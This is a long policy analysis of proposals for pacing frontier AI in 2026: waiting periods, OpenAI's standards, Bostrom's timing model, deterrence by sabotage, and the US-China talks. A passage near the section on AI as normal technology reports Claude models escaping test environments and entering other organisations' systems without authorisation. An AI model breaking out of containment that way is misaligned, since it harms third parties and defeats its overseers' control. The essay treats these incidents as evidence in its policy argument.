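A fingerprint identifies the waiting model, but somebody must still decide which models have to wait. Under annawang's scheme, the rule covers a family of models once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Developers would have an incentive to describe each advance as small, and annawang would penalise any that wrongly claimed an exemption.

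### OpenAI's shared technical standards

OpenAI published its proposal on 21 September 2026, three days before Trump was due to receive Xi at the White House. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that the proposal calls on the United States to lead other countries in developing standards for frontier models. The effort would build on the AI safety institutes that Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and Britain have set up. The list does not include China. The effort would run through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, and through national industry groups.

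The standards could cover measurement, human oversight and incident reporting. Measurement could include how much research AI systems do on their own inside a company. Oversight standards could specify which automated research processes should trigger an immediate human review, and incident reports could use common severity levels. OpenAI wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely".

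Each government would decide whether and how to write the standards into its own law. OpenAI specified that they would not be licences, compulsory reviews before release, or approval requirements. The standards are easier to accept because a government gives up no authority by joining. They could also make a stricter agreement easier to reach later, because two governments that measure automated research differently, or that disagree on what counts as a serious incident, will struggle to negotiate limits on either.

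But a country could help write the standards and then ignore them, and a company could measure its automated research accurately while letting it accelerate. OpenAI compares its proposal with aviation, where countries share technical standards and keep national control. However, national aviation regulators refuse to certify aircraft that do not meet the requirements. The comparison supports common standards, but it also suggests they need a licensing authority to enforce them.

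In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and two colleagues wrote that the world would eventually need an agency for superintelligence similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would oversee projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict deployment. The 2026 standards would give no international body any of these powers.

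The two proposals differ less on what should happen first. In 2023 Altman and his colleagues also expected companies to start voluntarily and individual countries to follow, before any agency existed. OpenAI may therefore still want an inspectorate later, but its September proposal includes no step that would lead to one.

The standards are only part of OpenAI's policy. The company also supports state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, and a comprehensive federal framework. In a later plan, it promised to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards "with or without government support" and to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has gone further. Sloan (2026) quotes him in *Pacing consensus* as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until there are shared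 safety bars, and as saying that international coordination must become a top priority for governments.

OpenAI wrote in a set of recommendations that obviously no one should deploy superintelligent systems "without being able to robustly align and ...". This condition is technical and requires no international agreement. Without a law or an outside judge, each company would decide for itself whether it had met the condition, and a company under commercial pressure might decide too early that it had.

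### The employees' request for tools

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement, AI company employees called for an international effort to build tools that both versions need, but not for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to deliberately slow all frontier AI development. Leicht and Singer report that nearly 1,400 people had signed by mid-September.

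The statement does not specify who should decide to use the tools or when, so people who disagreed about those questions could both sign it. In the personal comments published with it, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that laboratories would start designing coordination mechanisms even before the government became involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that the race must slow through coordination.

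The signatures show that many people who build these systems think a slowdown may become necessary, but not that anyone can build the tools for one. Singer describes the science of verification as nascent and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. A supporter of national rules can take this as a reason to start at home, where a government can learn what works by ordering companies to admit inspectors. A supporter of a treaty might answer that methods designed for cooperative domestic companies may fail against a rival state, so international work should begin at once.

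### Is a domestic slowdown long enough?

Lifland, who expects alignment to need a slowdown of many years, reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown could be enough. But according to Parekh, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If they can slow down only by the length of their lead, they would gain at most about a year, and perhaps half that. Amodei hopes for an "extra year or two". His plan can start without Chinese cooperation, but gaining that much time may require it, unless export controls lengthen the American lead.

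The waiting period by itself would gain less. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Lifland, Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated its effects with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress.

| Length of wait | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90 days | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
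| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14 days | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |

The delays are short because research continues during the wait. Staff use the best AI model that has already completed its own wait, which is only slightly weaker. Both sets of estimates come from the same forecasting model, so they are not independent evidence. Lifland also stresses that his estimates are highly uncertain, and he assumed, generously, that the 60–90 day rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

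In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might come between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Even if a 14-day wait stopped all work for each generation, the total delay would be 84 days. He compares Anthropic's offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

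Amodei has several answers. The waiting period is only one of his five principles, an agency could extend it, and a capability threshold could hold back an unsafe model for as long as it remained unsafe. Mowshowitz reports two more answers from the November essay, that the United States has a big enough advantage to take reasonable precautions and that it has other ways to restrain China. Time gained close to the danger may also be more useful than time gained earlier, because researchers can then study more revealing models.

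The two sides agree on much of what a national law should contain. Lifland supports risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators, thinks the government should be able to block models, and calls the waiting period promising, though he would make it longer. They mainly disagree about how long alignment will take. National rules might provide another year for that work, but if it takes a decade, no country's rules can provide enough time, and the same laws would be useful mainly as preparation for an international agreement.

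### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, a scholar of politics and technology, objects to letting the companies design their own restraints. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions first, noting that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic listed in November, less than two weeks before the second essay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because the government would require Anthropic's competitors to adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has.

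Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluator. Supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it, and the threat of heavy fines gives banks a reason to act on their findings. Evaluators invited in by a company have no such power. Karpf also has concerns about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of that, while working beside Anthropic's staff with the same skills, will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn as much as the staff, he expects the money to come from the same funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

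In the November essay, Amodei answers part of this criticism by proposing to make evaluators compulsory and to let officials stop a company. In September he had already called on governments to impose the first step on other frontier companies, so Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Congress could also have a regulator choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the companies. The evaluators would then not depend on the company they were reviewing for their jobs, though the salary gap would still tempt them to leave.

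But Karpf's broader point holds. A company that helps to draft a law can steer it towards requirements that suit its business. Until a law passes, the companies set the pace. Parekh notes that Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments, so the company can end them when they become costly. Leicht thought in September that Congress was unlikely to act in time. Shultz, otherwise hostile to Amodei's essay, welcomed even voluntary evaluators because he thinks Congress should require them but doubts it will.

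### Export controls and cooperation with China

Amodei wants both to hold China back and to win its cooperation. In his September essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and against Chinese use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei admits pacing AI development will eventually need China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead.

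A wider lead could also provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AI as capable as people, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. On that view, using export controls to extend the lead gives Beijing more reason to act early, even as it gives American companies more time for safety work.

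The Toda Peace Institute objects to the order of the steps. It argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei says, governance cannot be limited to a group of democracies. It wants a United Nations process on verification before the next major advance in capability, and it wants the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks to have a central role in setting standards.

The reply follows from Amodei's limit on pacing. If China had all the chips it wanted, the American lead would shrink, and American companies would have less time to spend on safety before a competitor caught up. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient in frontier AI and argues that democracies must not squander their lead in it. Export controls also haven't prevented all cooperation. The American and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September, while the United States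 was still restricting chips, and Amodei has praised that step. But the channel doesn't require either country to give up any capability, so the agreement is weak evidence about whether China would accept a slowdown.

Washington could instead offer to relax some controls in return for limits it could verify. That would give China a material reason to agree, whereas Amodei's plan to keep the controls offers only greater safety. The offer would be risky, because China could keep the chips if the deal collapsed. Singer reads Beijing's rejection of pacing as a response to current geopolitics, and thinks it may soften if Chinese companies begin to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

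## The case against making deployment wait

Some people would not make the deployment of superintelligence wait for an international agreement, but their reasons differ widely. The Trump administration argues that a country that waits loses its lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points to the people who would die during a delay. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of sabotage could restrain rival states without a treaty. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would strengthen society's defences rather than limit development.

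### National advantage

The strongest form of the administration's argument holds even if AI is dangerous. A government can be sure only of its own restraint, and if American companies hold back alone, China may build superintelligence first. Amodei would limit any slowdown to the length of the American lead for the same reason. When asked in Ireland on 13 September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, President Trump answered that the United States leads China and that "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also expects winning to help address the risks. He could be right if the first country to build superintelligence can use it to defend itself against everyone else's.

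The administration also objects to international bodies as such. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opposed letting these bodies create frameworks for governing AI, and that the White House does not want global standards that Russia or China could shape. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to NBC News's *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

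In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that AI governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He said that policies built around speculative risks protect established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He added that centralising control in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control".

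These reasons count against a world regulator, but much less against a deal in which two governments each regulate their own companies and check on the other. Trump has gone further than Kratsios. As Xi's visit ended on 26 September, Trump said he would rather not combine efforts with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later he said working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. Yet the two governments had just agreed on their channel for AI incidents.

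Like Amodei's version, the argument is weaker against a halt that both countries observe. If both stopped at once and each could check the other, the American lead would stay roughly as it was. The United States would still lose the chance to pull further ahead, inspectors might learn its methods, and the other country would gain time to build up its chip industry. These drawbacks matter a great deal if the danger is small, but very little if the winner of the race would build something nobody can control.

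The argument depends on how large the risk is. Trump has compared warnings about it to the "hoaxes" of global warming and Russian interference, but the companies he expects to win the race disagree. Stanciuc, in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, points out that the call to slow down came from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which build most of the American frontier models. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, writes that even Xi's position differs from Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is."

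In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, telling companies to slow down if their unreleased models scare them and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Sacks added that they have a selfish reason to be careful, since they could face huge lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Liability may well make companies more careful. But Trump says a country that slows down alone hands the lead to its rival, and a company that slows down alone, as Sacks expects, has the same problem.

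The administration does not oppose every delay. Garekar reports that in June 2026 it banned two advanced Anthropic models for about two weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. But it rejects conditions that would give a foreign government or an international body a say over American deployment. It therefore mainly argues that an agreement is not worth giving up that control, although Trump, in his "hoax" remarks, also denied that anyone needs one. Neither claim implies that China would refuse an agreement.

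The US position could also change with the president. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes it as a departure from the Biden years, when the country backed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and led a UN resolution on AI in 2024.

### The cost of delay

Waiting also means forgoing benefits, regardless of who is ahead. In his New Delhi speech, Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, which he thinks could have been the basis for an abundant future if people had not abandoned it. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, made a similar case when he presented a "Declaration on AI Opportunity" in June 2026, saying that governments should treat AI as an engine of growth and not primarily as something to restrict (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

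Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures the harm of waiting in years of life. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks a superintelligence that worked as intended could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which Kokotajlo uses, because someone who declines to play is safe, whereas everyone now alive will die fairly soon without a medical revolution.

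He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person alive has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching then lengthens the average life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%.

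The threshold is this high almost entirely because of the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%. It also falls if people care less about years that are further away. With a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today and one of 40 years about 18, so the threshold drops to roughly 44%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the threshold would rise to about 72%.

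The more useful part of the paper calculates how long to wait. The answer depends mainly on four variables: the death rate before launch, the death rate afterwards, the risk of catastrophe if developers launched today, and the speed at which safety research reduces that risk. Suppose the risk is 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die before the launch, and they would have had an 80% chance of surviving an immediate one, so the loss is 2.5% × 0.8 = 2 points. The two almost cancel, and the best wait is only eight months. If the risk were 50%, waiting a year would lower it by 5 points, the loss would be about 1.25 points, and the best wait would be more than nine years.

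The table gives Bostrom's best waiting times when people do not discount the future.

| Yearly cut in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
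| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a middling speed. If research is very fast, the work is soon done, and if it achieves nothing, people die while they wait for no benefit. In general, waiting stops paying once the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after launch and k is the rate at which the risk shrinks. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, p* is about 19%. If it halves the risk each year, p* is about 3%. With the 10% chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues work from, developers would launch immediately in the first case and wait about a year and a half in the second. Someone who puts the risk at 50% could accept the whole model and still want a slowdown of about a decade, which is close to what the AI Futures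 Project proposes.

If the risk is 50% and there is no safety progress, discounting the future at 3% changes the best choice from launching now to never launching.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety research proceeds at a steady pace. Researchers can learn far more once they have the system itself to study, so he supposes that the risk falls quickly for the first few months after developers reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he does not sharply separate from superintelligence. It falls more slowly for another year and then only gradually. On his figures, the risk roughly halves in the first sixteen months. In one scenario AGI is five years away, and the best pause after reaching it is nine months if today's risk is 20% and about two years if it is 80%. Bostrom's summary of the strategy, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means that developers should move quickly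 towards AGI and then be ready to pause before deploying it fully.

A treaty could fit that strategy if it were ready in time. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. He is more worried about a broad prohibition. Some parties might cheat in secret, accusations of cheating could start a conflict, and enforcement could become totalitarian. A tightly enforced global ban would also leave nowhere for development to continue, so it could become permanent by default. But he grants that a national moratorium with a military exemption would push AI work into the armed forces, and that an international ban might avoid this.

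Bostrom's argument is therefore about the harm of waiting for an agreement, and it is strongest against a strict requirement with no end date. Years of negotiation reduce the risk only if safety research continues meanwhile or the resulting deal makes development more careful. He also shows that a plan that responds to safety tests does better than a fixed launch date, since developers can launch sooner if the results are good and later if they are bad. That supports making deployment depend on evidence of safety, with or without a treaty.

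Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work, which is the largest omission in his analysis. Extinction would prevent all future lives, while a delay of some decades would prevent very few. He notes that his 2003 work, which counted future generations, found that very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely. But *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delay tends to reduce the total risk of extinction only if AI is more dangerous than all other threats combined. Otherwise, delay tends to increase it, because a superintelligence that arrived sooner could protect people from engineered diseases and other new technologies.

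The surgery comparison has a weakness too. A patient consents to an operation that endangers only the patient, whereas whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, whose criticism of Anthropic's short waiting period appears above, calls Bostrom's paper a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

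### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a way for states to restrain one another without first signing an agreement. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

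If a state tries to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals lose if it succeeds and may lose just as badly if it cannot control the system. They therefore have good reason to stop the project, and large AI projects are easy to damage. A rival could corrupt a training run through a cyberattack or, in the extreme, bomb the data centre. A state that expects this response gains little by starting, so it holds back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing incentives that states already have and are not advising anyone to attack. They think careful management could discourage dangerous projects and prevent escalation.

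If rivals would wreck a country's superintelligence project shortly before it finished, that country could not turn its lead into dominance. This would undermine the argument from national advantage, that "whoever wins AI wins", because it assumes that the other countries will let someone win.

Critics doubt that anyone could tell when a developer had crossed the red lines on which deterrence depends. A nuclear test shakes the ground, and satellites can detect a missile launch. But a training run that will produce superintelligence uses the same chips, buildings and electricity as one that will produce a better chatbot. Better algorithms can greatly increase a model's ability without any visible construction. Outsiders may not know about a model that a company uses only internally, and even the company may not know that it is close to superintelligence.

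A government that has to guess whether a developer is building superintelligence may attack an ordinary commercial project and start a war, or wait for proof and act too late. Recursive self-improvement would make acting too late more likely by shortening the time between the first clear sign and the finished system. A developer may also mistake covert sabotage for an accidental training failure and try again.

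Defenders of deterrence can answer that spies might discover what satellite images don't show, and that uncertainty can make leaders cautious. A quiet cyberattack also does less harm than an airstrike if the suspicion is wrong. But if governments attacked on slight suspicion, they would attack often. They could reduce the guesswork by agreeing on what counts as a dangerous project, declaring their largest data centres and letting inspectors in, but those steps would already give them most of what a treaty requires.

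The proposal denies that a formal agreement is needed, but it would still restrict when developers could deploy. A country bidding for dominance would have to wait until its rivals lacked the will or the means to stop it. Sabotage looks more useful as a punishment for breaking an agreement than as a replacement for one.

### Resilience and AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor question whether superintelligence is the right thing to plan for. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to change the world as electricity did, through slow adoption by people and organisations. Narayanan's slides on the paper describe the transformative effects as occurring "over decades". On this view, a laboratory invention has little effect until businesses rebuild their work around it, which leaves time to notice and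 fix problems.

Narayanan and Kapoor would make resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the main defence against catastrophe. Hospitals and power companies could secure their computers, for example, and laboratories that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous sequences. These measures would help whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or none. A follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls attempts to keep powerful AI from spreading "brittle" because they rely on a single chokepoint. If one laboratory leaks its model, a policy that depended on nobody having it fails everywhere at once. They also warn that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures meant for an uncontrollable superintelligence will make things much worse.

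Two statements from 2026 support part of this view. Kratsios said in February that a billion people use America's leading AI platforms, but still called adoption "the critical bottleneck" in transforming industries. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique by oliviahelens, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

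The pace of AI's capabilities fits the view much less well. People inside the leading companies think that automated AI research and AI more able than the best humans may both be close. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy does little to delay either development, because a company can use AI in its own AI research without waiting for hospitals or banks to change how they work.

Some harm has also come before release. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta disclosed testing incidents of their own. None of these incidents required anyone to adopt a product, so they are evidence against relying on slow adoption. They are also evidence for resilience, because better-secured computers would have helped. No incident so far can show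 whether the same defences would hold against a system far more capable than the people who built them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also describe only what they consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities. Someone who thinks AI will most likely be a normal technology could still want an agreement to protect against a 10% chance of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that this protection is itself dangerous if AI turns out to be one. They deny that a restrictive agreement is needed if AI behaves as they expect, and they doubt that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. Neither objection would apply to cooperation on resilience. Rival governments could share methods for detecting disease outbreaks or repairing software without slowing any developer.

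The follow-up essay adds a warning for governments that choose neither course. It argues that if they don't invest heavily in resilience, they will eventually have to take extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective. The two-week ban on Anthropic's models in June was a small example. The White House had no AI safety law to use, so it had to rely on export controls.

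## Whether the United States, China and other governments will agree

A government deciding whether to hold back from superintelligence must weigh what it would gain if its rival also held back against what it would lose if the rival carried on. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple way to compare the two.

### When waiting pays

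Suppose two countries must each choose between waiting for agreed standards and racing ahead, without knowing what the other will choose. The scores below are invented, and higher is better. If both wait, each scores 4, because researchers have time to make the technology safe. If both race, each scores 2. If only one waits, it scores 0 and the other scores 3.

| One country's score | The other waits | The other races |
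|---|---|---|
| It waits | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the other country waits. On average, waiting scores 4p and racing scores 3p + 2(1 − p), which equals 2 + p. Waiting is therefore better when

4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each country does best if both wait, so neither has a reason to race if it expects the other to wait. But a government that sees a 60% chance of its rival waiting expects a payoff of 2.4 from waiting and 2.6 from racing, so it races. If the rival reasons the same way, both race and each gets 2, less than if both had waited.

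If the score for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing scores 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from waiting for any probability p. Each country therefore races, whatever it expects the other to do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust cannot solve it, because a country that trusts its rival completely still gains by breaking its own promise to wait.

President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins" implies a score of 5 for racing alone. People who want agreement first think a country that raced alone would probably lose control of what it built, so they would put that score at 3 or lower. Miotti goes further, arguing that no government has an interest in a technology that could overpower its own forces. If a race ends in disaster whoever finishes first, every outcome scores 0 except both waiting, and a country loses nothing by waiting. Amodei's plan fits a stag hunt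 with a low p. He wants China to cooperate eventually, but he would not let American companies slow down by more than their lead in the hope that it will.

The two governments may score the outcomes differently. If Washington gives 5 to racing while the other side holds back, and Beijing gives it 3, Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing expects this and races too, because it scores 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. Convincing only the more cautious government therefore achieves little.

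Inspection could change the scores. Suppose inspectors had a two-in-three chance of catching a country that raced in secret, in time for the other to resume racing. A country that raced alone would then score 5 × 1/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 3 on average, which would turn the prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt.

Real governments have more than two options, because they can slow down by degrees. They also deal with each other repeatedly, so each can reward the other for showing restraint or respond when it doesn't. This reciprocity only works until somebody builds a superintelligence powerful enough to end the competition.

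### Summits from 2023 to early 2026

Governments have been signing general statements about AI safety since November 2023, when the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, but the declaration was not binding. China took part in the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement on managing the risks of frontier models.

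The United States and China reversed their earlier positions in Paris in February 2025. China was among about 60 signatories of a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A year later, in New Delhi, Kratsios argued that AI governance must be local.

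American and Chinese officials also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks but announced no result. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these agreements limits what a country's own developers may build.

### The United Nations in September 2026

According to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the Statement on Superintelligence. On 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards are "unravelling". The same day, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that humans must keep control of AI.

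The next day the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, used his farewell address to call for "responsible pacing" of AI. The presidents of France and Finland also pressed for stronger controls. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

On 23 September Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, addressed the Security Council and called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models, and better disclosure of incidents. The Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China are permanent members and can each veto them, so the Council cannot impose standards that either government rejects.

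### The Washington summit

The United States and China began discussing AI during trade talks in New York, a few days before Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's commerce ministry called this their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the governments agreed at the summit to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw an effort to make stability between the countries "more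 durable and institutionalized".

The United States and China described the dialogue differently. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the White House calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, expected it to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions. China did not mention either topic in its public summary.

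Neither government has said publicly who will staff the incident channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks, the main disagreement is over who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security. China does not want the United States to set that threshold alone.

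Even a well-designed channel would inform the governments only after something had gone wrong. It could make each more willing to believe the other, which would raise p, but it would not require any developer to wait.

### The White House accord

Four days after Xi left, Trump and the heads of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that the two-page text asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

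1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also ensure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

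The accord applies to training as well as release, so it covers some internal work that a condition on release alone would miss. But the outside auditor reports to the company's own board, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

No Chinese company signed the accord, and the six companies' promises do not depend on what Chinese companies do. The accord could still help negotiators later. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they acknowledged that legislators may eventually turn the measures into law. If they do, American officials could propose a national standard to China instead of the current voluntary one, which a Chinese negotiator could reasonably refuse to treat as an American commitment.

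### Shenzhen, and the dialogue due in November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), but he did not offer to slow anything down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials had talked "at a technical level" but had nothing to announce (Prokerala, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026).

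After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI. He said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it.

In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Stan (2026), in *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says*, reports that a senior Chinese official announced before the leaders met that APEC's members had reached an "important consensus" on AI. The official gave no details.

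There is no clear evidence that the separate AI dialogue took place in November. On 8 October, China's foreign ministry declined to say when the dialogue would meet or whether senior officials would attend (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). The governments had not announced a date by 17 November. On 24 November, five days after the presidents met, legal scholar Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for that month. Since then, neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue met, or to have published anything from it.

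Officials may have met quietly, or they may have treated the presidents' talks as the dialogue. In either case, the known results from November are undefined guardrails and an understanding about military decisions.

### What China says it wants

China publicly favours international governance more than the United States does. In late September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the United Nations should play the central role in a fair and reasonable system of global AI governance. He also said China was willing to keep talking with the United States, which he called part of building a stable relationship based on respect, fairness and equality (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)).

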